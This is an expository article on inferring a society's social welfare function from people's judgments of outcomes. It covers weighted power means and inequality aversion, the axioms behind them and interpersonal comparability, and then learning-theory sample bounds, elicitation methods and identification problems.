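# Inferring a society's social welfare function from human judgments of collective outcomes

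## What a social welfare function is and what inferring one involves

A social welfare function is a rule for judging how well a group is doing, given how well each of its members is doing. Economists use these functions to compare taxes, health programmes and other policies that help some people more than others. The term goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Abram Bergson. One can argue for a particular function from principle, or infer one by collecting people's judgments about which outcomes are better for a group and working out which function would have produced those judgments. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, observe that nobody can analyse optimal policy without such a function, but that economists have hardly asked the public what form it should take for wellbeing, as opposed to income.

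A utility vector lists how well off each person is under one outcome, with one number per person. Suppose two policies affect a group of two people, and the utility vector is (9, 1) under the first policy and (4, 4) under the second. The first policy has the higher total, 10 against 8, but the worst-off person does better under the second. A social welfare function assigns each vector a single number, or at least ranks the vectors, and the ranking determines which policy counts as better for the two people together.

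A voting rule uses only each person's ranking of the options. If our two people vote between (9, 1) and (4, 4), the first picks (9, 1), the second picks (4, 4), and the vote is tied. They would split the same way between (4.1, 1) and (4, 4), even though the first person would gain only 0.1 from (4.1, 1). Because the rankings are the same, no voting rule can treat the two cases differently. Averaging can, since (9, 1) has a higher average than (4, 4) and (4.1, 1) has a lower one.

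*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in the training of language models, where people typically report only which of two responses they prefer. In its example, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average utility is the same for both, but the product of the utilities of one person from each half is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. A single comparison from each person shows an even split, as it would if the population did not care either way.

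### The power-mean family

There are infinitely many possible welfare functions, and no finite set of judgments could pick one out unless somebody narrowed the field beforehand. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, narrow it to the weighted power means. For people with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ that sum to one, the power mean is

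$$M(u; w, p) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i u_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

In words: raise every utility to the power p, take the weighted average, then undo the power. The weights are equal when everybody has the same say. At p = 0 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place, which for two equally weighted people is the square root of the product of their utilities. A single number, p, then governs how much inequality matters. With equal weights the running example comes out like this:

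| p | α | Criterion | Score of (9, 1) | Score of (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Average (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 | (9, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | 1 | Geometric mean (Nash) | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| −1 | 2 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| −∞ | ∞ | Minimum (maximin) | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |

Economists trace the utilitarian criterion to Jeremy Bentham. Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that it tempers the influence of people who already have a lot. Starting from utilities of (9, 1), one more point for the first person raises the product from 9 to 10, while one more point for the second raises it to 18. Maximin, which counts only the lowest utility, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied the idea to what he called primary goods, not utility.

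The example is useful because the two outcomes tie at p = 0.5, so a single choice between them puts a bound on p. The score of (4, 4) is 4 for every p. The score of (9, 1) rises steadily with p, so it passes 4 only once, at p = 0.5 (the square roots of 9 and 1 are 3 and 1, their average is 2, and 2 squared is 4). So if someone judges by a member of this family, picking (9, 1) means their p is above 0.5, and picking (4, 4) means it is below.

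Economists usually write the family in another form, the isoelastic or Atkinson function, which is the one Layard and Oparina estimate. Leaving out a constant for the units, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i^{\,1-\alpha}$$

with the sum of logarithms standing in at α = 1. The exponent 1 − α plays the part of p, hence α = 1 − p. The root in the first formula and the fraction in front of the second change the size of the scores without changing their order.

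α can be read directly as inequality aversion. In this form, the value of a small gain to a person at utility U is proportional to U^(−α). At α = 0, a gain is worth the same whoever receives it. A small gain to a person at utility 1 is worth three times the same gain to a person at 9 when α = 0.5, nine times when α = 1, and eighty-one times when α = 2. Ratios like these are welfare weights. Philosophers call a rule prioritarian if it adds up utilities after transforming them to give extra weight to gains to worse-off people. In this family, every rule with a positive, finite α is prioritarian, including Nash welfare.

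### The principles behind the family

Power means are convenient, but Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, gives a better reason to use them by deriving the family from a list of axioms, most of which seem uncontroversial. The score must rise if one person gains and nobody loses. Anonymity requires (9, 1) and (1, 9) to score the same, since it doesn't matter who has which utility (if the weights differ, each weight moves with its owner). Separability requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. If a third person has utility 6 in both of two outcomes, raising that to 100 in both must not change how the outcomes are ranked. Scale invariance requires the ranking to stay the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number, such as ten. The weighted power means are the only functions that satisfy these axioms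 together with continuity, a rule that splitting a group into identical subgroups changes nothing, and a convention fixing the units.

None of this rules out a preference for inequality. With p = 2, moving two points from the first person to the second changes (9, 1) to (7, 3) and lowers the score from about 6.4 to about 5.4. The transfer principle excludes such cases. In Cousins's version, moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, never makes things worse, so p must be 1 or less. (Most empirical work states the principle for income and says that the transfer improves the distribution.) The step from (9, 1) to (4, 4) is not a pure transfer, because the first person loses five points and the second gains only three. It resembles a leaky-bucket question, which asks how much can be lost in a transfer from rich to poor before the transfer stops being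 worthwhile.

That leaves every p of 1 or less. Cousins shows that stronger axioms narrow the range further, though each is harder to accept. If we require every gain to count, even while somebody is at zero, then p must be above 0. This rules out Nash welfare, because a product with a zero in it stays at zero however much the others gain. We might instead worry about Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much out of resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. To guarantee that one person's gains can't raise the score without limit, p must be below 0. For example, compare the outcomes (x, 1) and (4, 4). By the average, (x, 1) wins once x passes 7, and by the geometric mean, once x passes 16. At p = −1, (4, 4) scores 4 and (x, 1) never reaches 2, so no x is large enough.

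These two demands contradict each other, and there are reasons to accept each. Cousins does not claim that mathematics can determine the right p, and accepts that the spread of admissible functions may reflect real variation in people's moral views. Human judgments might help to choose p. The axioms are also open to doubt, and when researchers put them to members of the public, many reject some of them.

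### Comparing one person's utility with another's

This assumes that the first person's 9 and the second person's 1 are on the same scale. The project cannot start without some assumption of this kind, because of a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn individual rankings alone into a group ranking while meeting four conditions: it works for any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without considering how people rank the others, and does not let one person dictate the result.

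Amartya Sen reopened the question in 1970 by letting the rule take utilities as input. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) reviews the work that followed and notes that Arrow's "social welfare function" takes rankings, whereas Sen called a rule that takes utilities a "social welfare functional". Recent work on learning such rules uses Arrow's term for the kind of rule Sen defined. Arrow's result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is known only on that person's own scale, but it no longer holds once utilities can be compared between people. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) call richer information of this kind the most promising way to escape the theorem.

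How much comparability is needed depends on the criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, maximin needs only comparisons of level (who is worse off than whom), utilitarianism needs comparisons of gains and losses, and prioritarian rules need both, plus a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to everybody's utility in the running example changes the choice to one between (19, 11) and (14, 14). The average still favours the first outcome and the minimum still favours the second, but the geometric mean of (19, 11) is about 14.5, so the Nash rule now favours the first outcome instead of the second. The Nash verdict is therefore arbitrary if the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

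Multiplying only the second person's scores by ten gives (9, 10) against (4, 40). This time the average and the minimum both reverse their rankings. The Nash ranking stays the same because both products grow by a factor of ten. So Nash welfare does not need a common unit, provided that everyone's zero is fixed.

Roberts examines the case where levels and differences are comparable between people but the scale has no natural zero. A judge who finds (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good must then find (9, 12) and (6, 18) just as good, because they only rescale the gaps between (8, 14) and (10, 10). Such a judge cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Estimating an α strictly between zero and infinity requires a scale with a natural zero.

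Some judgments need much less comparability between people. In an example of Sen's that Roberts repeats, we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without a precise exchange rate between his utility and theirs. For a full welfare function, researchers usually assume the comparability they need and then look for signs that the assumption is tolerable. Layard and Oparina do this for the life-satisfaction question that most governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask, with answers from 0 to 10. They point out that people who answer twice are about equally inconsistent at every point of the scale, which suggests that the points are evenly spaced. They also note that the answers correlate with people's circumstances, which would hardly happen if one person's 7 had nothing to do with another's. This is reasonable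 support for rough comparability, but it does little to show that 0 on the questionnaire is a true zero, as a prioritarian formula requires.

### From judgments to a function

Pardeshi and colleagues motivate their work with the example of American health officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing a school helped medically vulnerable people and arguably harmed students and parents a great deal. If the officials were roughly maximising some social welfare function, which is a substantial assumption, inferring that function might help outsiders understand the officials' priorities or imitate a successful decision maker in new cases.

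A researcher first has to choose a family of functions, and that choice is itself an assumption. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops an alternative to the power means, in which each outcome's score is its weighted average under the least favourable weights in an admissible range. If the second person's weight can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, (9, 1) scores 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, so it ranks below (4, 4), which scores 4. A wider range means more aversion to inequality. The range can also change with the overall level of welfare, so that in triage, for instance, the criterion can be closer to utilitarian when welfare is low. Judgments that followed such a criterion would violate scale invariance, so no single p would describe them.

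Both approaches also assume welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter, not how the outcome came about. If a judge cares whether the first person earned that 9, whatever the judge imagined about this will affect the fitted p without being visible in it.

Studies often show respondents incomes rather than utilities, which changes what α means. Suppose (9, 1) and (4, 4) are incomes and each person's utility is the square root of their income. The utility vectors are then (3, 1) and (2, 2), which have the same average, so a plain utilitarian is indifferent between them. Someone who sees only the incomes cannot tell this utilitarian from a person with an inequality aversion of 0.5. Layard and Oparina note that economists who estimate such a function over incomes typically attribute the curvature to the diminishing value of money and treat the underlying welfare function as utilitarian.

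Researchers gather these judgments in different ways. Questionnaires present principles such as the transfer principle, either in words or as pairs of income lists. Surveys ask leaky-bucket questions, offer a choice between two imagined societies, or ask directly how much an improvement is worth at each level of life satisfaction. In laboratory experiments, a participant may act as a spectator, dividing money among others with no effect on their own payoff, or may choose behind a veil of ignorance, knowing that they will occupy one of the positions but not which. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) surveys these methods and distinguishes them from inverse-optimum studies, which infer value judgments from the policies that governments have adopted. Some participatory projects build a stakeholder model for each person, a statistical model that predicts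 how that person would rank new options. People's comparisons of language model responses are another source of judgments.

The remaining step is to fit the parameters to a judge's answers. A judge who picks (4, 4) over (9, 1) has a p below 0.5. The outcomes (16, 1) and (4, 4) tie at p = 0, so if the same judge picks (16, 1) over (4, 4), p lies between 0 and 0.5, and α therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. Further questions can narrow the interval. Because real judges contradict themselves, Pardeshi and colleagues look for the parameters that disagree with the fewest answers, or treat mistakes as more likely when two outcomes score nearly the same. They also consider judges who give each outcome a number, but concede that this is more demanding for a decision maker than a plain choice. Learning theory addresses how many answers are enough.

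Inferring the function is harder if the weights are also unknown. A judge who is indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4) may weight the two people equally and have p = 0.5, or may be a utilitarian with no aversion to inequality who gives the second person a weight of 0.625. Repeating the question can't distinguish these two judges, but swapping the people can. Between (1, 9) and (4, 4), the first judge is still indifferent, while the second picks the unequal outcome because it scores 6 and the equal one scores 4.

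Even a trustworthy estimate of α shows only what the judges endorse, and they may be wrong. Layard and Oparina acknowledge this, calling the shape of the function an ethical question with no scientific answer, and they justify their survey by the needs of political decision making. They also describe the resulting weights as "ethically grounded", a stronger claim that requires the further premise that policy ought to reflect the population's values.

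Schokkaert and Tarroux are more cautious. They write that majority support does not make a view of justice acceptable, and that unpopularity is no argument against one. They still find evidence of public opinion useful, because a theory of justice cannot be put into practice in a democracy without public support, and even a reformer who thinks the public is mistaken has to know what it believes. They also appeal to reflective equilibrium, the method, associated with Rawls, of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two are consistent. Philosophers using this method have mostly relied on their own judgments, and Schokkaert and Tarroux suspect that the intuitions of highly educated male professors with incomes in the top tenth may be badly skewed. On this view, if most people choose (4, 4) over (9, 1), a utilitarian has to explain the result, though it does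 not refute utilitarianism. The average may be the wrong rule, or the respondents may have read the numbers as money.

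## Learning theory: how many judgments are enough to recover a welfare function

Suppose a judge ranks outcomes by a weighted power mean. Pardeshi and colleagues worked out how many of the judge's answers a researcher must collect before the fitted function predicts further answers well. They study two tasks. In one, the judge gives every outcome a welfare score, so (9, 1) might get a 3 and (4, 4) a 4. In the other, the judge only picks the better outcome of each pair. For both tasks, they compare a researcher who already knows each person's weight with one who must learn the weights along with the exponent p.

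*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves a theorem that shows why results like this need a narrow family of functions. The theorem concerns two people who care about d objectives, and it assumes only that each person's utility is 0 or 1 and never falls when an objective improves. Any procedure that finds the option with the highest total utility at least two thirds of the time then needs an amount of information that grows exponentially with d. Although the theorem is about individual utilities, a welfare function also rises with each of its d inputs, so we should expect the same exponential growth if we assumed nothing more about it.

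### Probably approximately correct learning

The guarantees follow the standard framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The judge compares pairs of outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which the researcher need not know. The researcher collects n answers and picks the welfare function in the family that disagrees with the fewest of them. The error of this fitted function is the chance that it mispredicts the judge's answer to a new pair from the same distribution.

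A real judge may not follow any power mean exactly, so even the best power mean can have some error. The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function's error is at most ε above the lowest error in the family. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, there is at least a 95% probability that the fitted function's error is no more than ten percentage points above that of the best power mean. The sample complexity is the smallest number of judgments n that achieves this for every judge and every distribution.

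How large n has to be depends on how flexible the family is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains this measure with a story about Alice, a theorist who wants to confirm her theory of choice, and Bob, a journal editor. Alice chooses the questions a subject is asked but can't tamper with the answers. If some version of her theory could explain every possible pattern of answers to her questionnaire, the experiment could not have refuted the theory, and Bob should not be impressed. The theory is then said to "shatter" the questionnaire. The VC dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire that the theory shatters.

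For example, two questions from the last section compare outcomes for two equally weighted people. In the first, (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie at p = 0.5, and in the second, (16, 1) and (4, 4) tie at p = 0. There are four possible pairs of answers, but power means can produce only three of them. Choosing (9, 1) in the first question and (4, 4) in the second would require p to be both above 0.5 and below 0. Power means can produce at most three pairs of answers to any two questions about two equally weighted people, because each answer changes at most once as p rises. So the VC dimension of this small family is 1.

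Basu and Echenique point out that some models with only one free parameter have infinite VC dimension. The textbook example is a sine wave of adjustable frequency, which can fit any pattern of labels. Power means therefore needed a separate argument. Economists have few existing results to draw on, because the VC dimension is known for very few economic models (*How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, 2020).

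### Why the dimension is small

With three people, the preferred outcome can change and then change back as p increases, so a single answer no longer puts a simple upper or lower bound on p. Suppose the outcomes are (1, 125, 216) and (8, 27, 343), with equal weights. A utilitarian (p = 1) picks the second because its total is higher, 378 against 342, and a Nash judge (p = 0) picks it because its product is higher. But a judge with p = 0.5 picks the first, because its square roots add up to about 26.9 and the second's to about 26.5.

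Pardeshi and colleagues prove a limit on how many times the preferred outcome can change as p varies. They write each $u_i^p$ as $\exp(p \log u_i)$, which turns the difference between two outcomes into a sum of exponentials in p. A generalisation of Descartes' rule of signs then limits how many times the sum can cross zero. With d people and known weights, the preferred outcome changes at most 2d − 1 times as p runs from minus infinity to infinity. With equal weights it changes at most d − 1 times, so no three-person example can flip more than twice, as the earlier one does.

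If each comparison flips at most 2d − 1 times, then n comparisons cut the line of possible values of p into at most (2d − 1)n + 1 intervals, and no answer changes within an interval. The family shatters the n comparisons only if it produces all $2^n$ patterns of answers. For 18 people, nine comparisons produce at most 316 intervals, but there are 512 patterns, so the VC dimension is at most 8. The general bound in the paper is $2(\log_2 d + 1)$, so doubling the number of people adds only 2 to it. A construction shows that the dimension is also at least about $\log_2 d + 1$, so it does grow with the number of people. Pardeshi and colleagues found this surprising, because it was not obvious that a family with one unknown should be more complex for larger groups.

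Unknown weights make the problem harder. For a fixed p, the judge is comparing $\sum w_i u_i^p$ with $\sum w_i v_i^p$ (in reverse if p is negative), which is linear in the weights. Each comparison therefore splits the space of possible weights with a flat cut, and n such cuts allow at most $(n+1)^d$ patterns of answers. As p moves, the cuts tilt. New patterns can appear only at values of p where d of the vectors that define the cuts become linearly dependent, and a determinant argument bounds the number of these values. Multiplying everything together gives

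$$(n+1)^d \cdot 2^d \cdot d! \cdot \binom{n}{d}$$

patterns at most, and $2^n$ overtakes this by the time n reaches about $8(d \log_2 d + 1)$. For 18 people this bound is roughly 608, against 10 when the weights are known. The dimension must be at least d − 1, because at p = 1 the task is ordinary linear classification. That leaves a gap of a logarithmic factor between the two bounds.

The printed lemma swaps its two lower bounds, giving d − 1 for known weights and $\log_2 d + 1$ for unknown weights. This can't be right, because with 18 people the known-weights dimension would be at least 17, which exceeds the upper bound in the same lemma. The proof assigns the bounds correctly.

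Basu and Echenique's results indicate that the number of judgments needed depends heavily on the family of welfare functions considered. They study people choosing between uncertain prospects, but the mathematics carries over if we read "person" for "state of the world" and "weight" for "probability". Expected utility then corresponds to weighted utilitarianism with unknown weights, and its VC dimension equals the number of states. Choquet expected utility is more flexible because it doesn't require probabilities to be additive, but its VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states. In one example, learning it to a required standard takes more than 250 observations with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20. In the max–min model, a person judges each prospect by the worst probability distribution in some set. With three or more states, this model's VC dimension is infinite,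 so no amount of data is enough.

The max–min model has the same form as the alternative to power means in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, which scores each outcome under the least favourable weights in a range. If a researcher allowed every possible set of weights, comparisons could never guarantee good predictions. Basu and Echenique add that the dimension becomes finite once the set has a bounded number of corners. So this alternative is usable, but only with further restrictions. (Maximin itself causes no difficulty within the power means, where it is just the single case p = −∞.)

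*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) found a similar pattern in models of how people value payments over time. The dimension of the most general discounting model grows linearly with the number of periods, while that of more structured models grows only logarithmically.

### Scores, comparisons and noise

When the judge gives scores, the family outputs numbers, so its complexity is measured by the pseudo-dimension. This is the VC dimension of the yes-or-no questions formed by giving each outcome a threshold and asking whether its score is above that threshold. A power mean never falls as p rises, so each answer switches at most once, from no to yes. Two questions can therefore produce at most three of the four possible answer patterns, and the pseudo-dimension is 1 however many people there are.

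The resulting sample sizes grow as follows, leaving out constants and the dependence on ε and δ:

| What the judge provides | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | ξ² | ξ² d log d |
| Comparisons without noise | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons, each flipped with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons with logistic noise | τ²κ² | τ²κ² d log d |

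Here ξ is the highest possible utility times the width of the utility range. It appears because the error on a score is a squared distance, which depends on the units. κ is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible utility, and τ in the table is the largest noise parameter the researcher allows.

The third row covers a judge who gives the wrong answer with the same probability ρ on every question. Pardeshi and colleagues correct for this by changing how they count mistakes. If ρ is 0.25, a disagreement with a recorded answer counts as 1.5 mistakes and an agreement as −0.5. On average, a correct prediction then counts as 0 mistakes and an incorrect one as 1, just as they would if the judge made no errors. The correction requires a larger sample, four times as large at ρ = 0.25 and 25 times as large at ρ = 0.4. The researcher also has to know or estimate ρ.

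It is more realistic to suppose that judges err mainly when two outcomes are close. In the logistic model, the chance of picking u over v is

$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\tau\left[\log M(u;w,p) - \log M(v;w,p)\right]\right)}$$

A Nash judge scores (9, 1) at 3 and (4, 4) at 4. This judge picks (4, 4) 57% of the time when τ = 1 and about 95% of the time when τ = 10. When τ = 0, every answer is random. The paper calls τ a temperature, which is confusing because a higher temperature means more randomness in most of machine learning but more consistent answers here.

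The bound in the last row gets worse as τ grows because that row, unlike the others, measures how well the researcher predicts the probability of each answer, and the loss function penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A larger τ allows for more consistent judges, so the fitted model may be more confident and a bad fit can produce a larger loss.

### What the bounds amount to in numbers

For noiseless comparisons with known weights, the theorem is

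$$\text{excess error} \le 16\sqrt{\frac{2(\log_2 d + 1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(8/\delta)}{n}}$$

With 18 people, δ = 0.05 and an excess error of 0.1, n is about 4.16 million comparisons. A judge answering one every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than a year. Below roughly 28,000 comparisons, the right-hand side exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With unknown weights, n rises to about 304 million.

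Nobody should read these as estimates of how much data a study needs. They hold for every judge and every distribution of questions, including the least convenient, and the proof is generous with its constants. Basu and Echenique quote a much lower rate for a judge who fits the family exactly, which is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC dimension} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a VC dimension of 8, this is about 110, ignoring an unspecified constant. Allowing for judges who don't fit the family typically replaces ε with ε², which raises 110 to about 1,100. Most of the remaining gap between 1,100 and four million comes from constants and a logarithmic factor. The useful part of the theorem is the growth rate, which shows that the number of people matters much only when the weights are unknown.

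### The algorithm and its tests

Even with enough data, finding the best-fitting function is hard. The preferred outcome can flip back and forth as p changes, so an algorithm that improves p in small steps can get stuck. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six people in which the right p is above 6, but such a search can stop between 3 and 4. The weights are easier to fit when p is fixed, so their algorithm tries 71 values of p, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1, and for each one adjusts the weights by gradient descent from several starting points. A run takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. They have no proof that gradient descent finds the best weights, and they warn that a population of 100 million could require a prohibitive amount of computation.

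The researchers tested the algorithm on utilities from statistical models of 18 real people involved with an American food-donation charity, each model fitted to that person's choices about where donations should go. They simulated the welfare judgments by picking a p and random weights, computing which outcomes the resulting power mean favoured, and adding noise. The tests can therefore show that the algorithm recovers a power mean from data that a power mean generated, but they provide no evidence that any human judge follows one.

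For welfare scores, the true p was 2.72. The fitted p and weights approached their true values as the noise fell and the sample grew. This p is a fair test of the algorithm but is unlikely to describe a policymaker, since any p above 1 violates the transfer principle. For comparisons, the true p was −1.62, with logistic noise. Predictions improved with more samples and more consistent answers. The fitted function's loss on new answers matched the true function's when the training set was large and the judge was inconsistent, but even the true function has a high loss with such a judge. The training sets had between 500 and 8,000 samples, a tiny fraction of the worst-case figure.

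In another simulation with invented utilities, only 71.4% of the training answers were correct on average. When the weights were known, the fitted functions still predicted more than 93% of clean answers on average, and group size made little difference. When the weights were unknown, accuracy fell as the group grew, at about the rate the theory predicts.

### Predicting answers without finding p

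In the runs with p = −1.62, the fitted p varied more between runs than it did with welfare scores, even where the predictions were good. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest this is because changing p affects the loss less when p is negative. Repeating the experiment with p = 1.62 recovered p much more consistently, which supports their explanation.

The running example shows why. The score of (9, 1) falls from 5 to 3 as p goes from 1 to 0, but only from 1.41 to 1.26 as p goes from −2 to −3. A question comparing (9, 1) with an equal outcome can therefore distinguish a judge with p = −2 from one with p = −3 only if the equal outcome gives each person between 1.26 and 1.41, and a random question will rarely do that.

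PAC guarantees are about prediction, so either value satisfies them. Basu and Echenique define the distance between two preferences as the probability that they lead to different choices, so two preferences can be close even if their parameters are far apart. For example, if every question offered a choice like (5, 5) against (4, 4), any p would predict perfectly and the researcher would learn nothing about inequality aversion.

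This hardly matters to a researcher who wants to imitate a decision maker in similar cases, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know the decision maker's values or apply the function to a new kind of choice. At p = −2, α is 3, and a small gain to a person at utility 1 is worth 729 times the same gain to a person at utility 9. At p = −3, it is worth 6,561 times as much. Two fitted functions can therefore agree on almost all of the data and still differ ninefold in the welfare weights a policy analyst would take from them.

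### Choosing the questions

All of this assumes that questions arrive at random. A researcher who can choose the questions needs far fewer. If one of the two outcomes gives everybody the same utility, the judge's answer changes at most once as p rises, for any number of people, so the researcher can search for p by bisection. Take the judge from the last section, whose two answers placed p between 0 and 0.5, and offer (9, 1) against (3.48, 3.48), which tie at p = 0.25. If the judge picks (9, 1), p is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each answer halves the interval, so seven answers are enough to separate all 71 values on Pardeshi and colleagues' grid, provided that the weights are known and the judge never errs. These seven answers also locate p itself, which the four million random ones are not guaranteed to do.

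Real judges err most on pairs that are nearly tied, and bisection keeps offering them such pairs. Suppose a judge has logistic noise with τ = 10. If the judge's p is 0.6, they will pick (9, 1) over (4, 4) only about 62% of the time. We would have to repeat the question around forty times, with independent errors, for the majority answer to be 95% likely to be right. If p is −2.9 and we compare (9, 1) with the equal outcome that ties with it at p = −3, the judge is right 52% of the time and we need about 1,800 repetitions. Choosing the questions well therefore doesn't solve the problem with negative values of p, and a study that reports a strongly negative p to one decimal place deserves suspicion.

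Computer scientists have developed this kind of questioning furthest for a related problem, metric elicitation. A classifier, such as a program that flags possible cancers, makes several kinds of mistake, and somebody has to decide how bad each kind is. Metric elicitation infers that person's priorities by asking which of two classifiers they prefer. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) explains that researchers evaluate such methods by how many questions they require and the quality of the recovered metric. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) contrasts metric elicitation with learning from comparisons that the researcher did not choose, which takes many more comparisons.

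The version closest to a welfare function is due to Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*. Their judge minimises

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{weighted errors overall} + \lambda \times \text{weighted gaps between groups}$$

so λ governs a trade-off between the total and its distribution, much as α does. They find the parts one at a time. First they ask about classifiers that treat every group identically, which makes the gaps zero and leaves only the error weights. Then they ask about classifiers for which they know in advance which group has the higher rate of each error, so that the gap term becomes linear and they can recover its weights with the same search. That leaves λ, which takes about forty questions at a search tolerance of one thousandth. The number of questions for the other weights grows in proportion to how many weights there are.

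Their guarantee limits the distance between the true and recovered parameters, which a PAC bound does not. It also allows for a judge who may answer wrongly when two classifiers' scores on the true metric fall within a small margin of each other, though the recovered parameters become less accurate as that margin widens. They too tested their method with simulated judges, using 100 randomly generated metrics for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and recovered the metrics closely.

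A similar separation should work for power means. When everybody has nearly the same utility, the judge's answers depend almost entirely on the weights, not on p. A researcher could first use outcomes close to equality, such as (10.1, 10) against (10, 10.2), to find the weights, and then use very unequal outcomes to find p. Again, the nearly equal outcomes are hard to tell apart.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first test of the basic method on people. Ten participants compared pairs of cancer classifiers, using diagrams that showed how many patients each classifier got right and wrong. Each step used four comparisons to halve the interval. The fitted weights varied widely. One participant valued a correctly detected cancer 1.8 times as much as a correctly cleared patient, and two others valued it about 31 times as much. Each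 participant then answered 15 more random questions. The fitted metrics predicted between 73% and 100% of each participant's answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten.

The study had no baseline, so we don't know whether a cruder rule, like always choosing the classifier that detects more cancers, would have predicted as well. Good predictions on random questions are also weak evidence for the exact weights, for the reasons above. The interviews afterwards may be more useful. Every participant knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found it easier to compare two classifiers than to put a number on the cost. If that carries over to welfare judgments, the method in the first row of the table needs relatively few judgments, but they are the kind people are least able to give, because each outcome has to be scored.

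### When the welfare function is known and the utilities are not

Cousins studies the reverse problem, in which the welfare function is given and the researcher estimates each group's utility from samples to find the option, or train the model, with the highest welfare. He calls this fair-PAC learning. Here the difficult values of p are those near zero. Suppose two equally weighted groups have utilities 1 and 0.0001, so Nash welfare is 0.01. If the researcher overestimates the second utility as 0.01, estimated Nash welfare rises to 0.1. An error of less than 0.01 in one utility therefore causes an error of 0.09 in Nash welfare, but an error of only about 0.005 in the average.

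Small groups increase the required sample size further. If the smallest group has a weight of one third, halving the permitted error multiplies Cousins's bound on the sample size by 64 under Nash welfare, compared with 4 under utilitarianism. The required sample grows only polynomially as long as p stays away from zero and no group has a negligible weight. Nash welfare is popular as a compromise between total utility and equality, but it is among the hardest criteria to apply reliably to estimated utilities.

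Two papers from 2026 also study this reverse problem. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that one question per person is enough to estimate average welfare if enough people answer. The number of people needed grows with the number of features that describe an option and with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. An inequality-averse criterion requires more data, because the researcher must also estimate how preferences vary across the population.

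Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, consider a planner who hands out a limited number of resources each round, such as tutoring slots in a school district, and learns how much a person benefits only by giving them one. Their algorithm's cumulative loss of welfare, compared with the best fixed policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It works for power means, where multiplying everybody's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, and for two other families. In the Kolm family, adding the same amount to everybody's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. In the Gini family, a person's weight depends on their rank from worst off to best off. Pardeshi et al. describe the 2024 work on inferring the function as addressing the complementary problem. That work's bounds cover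 only power means, so they don't show how many judgments it would take to identify a Kolm or Gini function.

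## Identification: separating people's utilities from the rule that combines them

Pardeshi and colleagues' learning guarantees allow for mistakes in the judge's comparisons of two outcomes, but they assume the researcher knows each person's utility from each outcome. In practice, researchers have to estimate those utilities. If the estimates are wrong, the fitted welfare function can match all the judge's answers and still misstate how much the judge cares about inequality.

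### Incomes and the curvature of utility

The utilitarian who thinks utility is the square root of income and the judge with α = 0.5 who takes utility to equal income both add up the square roots of the incomes. They therefore rank all possible lists of incomes the same way, so no income comparison can tell them apart.

Many other judges would give the same answers. Suppose a judge thinks that an income of y produces a utility of $y^c$, with c above zero, and has inequality aversion α over utilities. This judge adds up $y^{c(1-\alpha)}$. If e is the inequality aversion that a researcher estimates by treating incomes as utilities, then

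$$1 - e = c\,(1-\alpha)$$

Answers to questions about income identify e, but not c or α. An e of 0.5 is consistent with c = 1 and α = 0.5, c = 0.8 and α = 0.375, or c = 0.5 and α = 0. It is also consistent with c = 0.25 and α = −1, which means a preference for inequality in utility.

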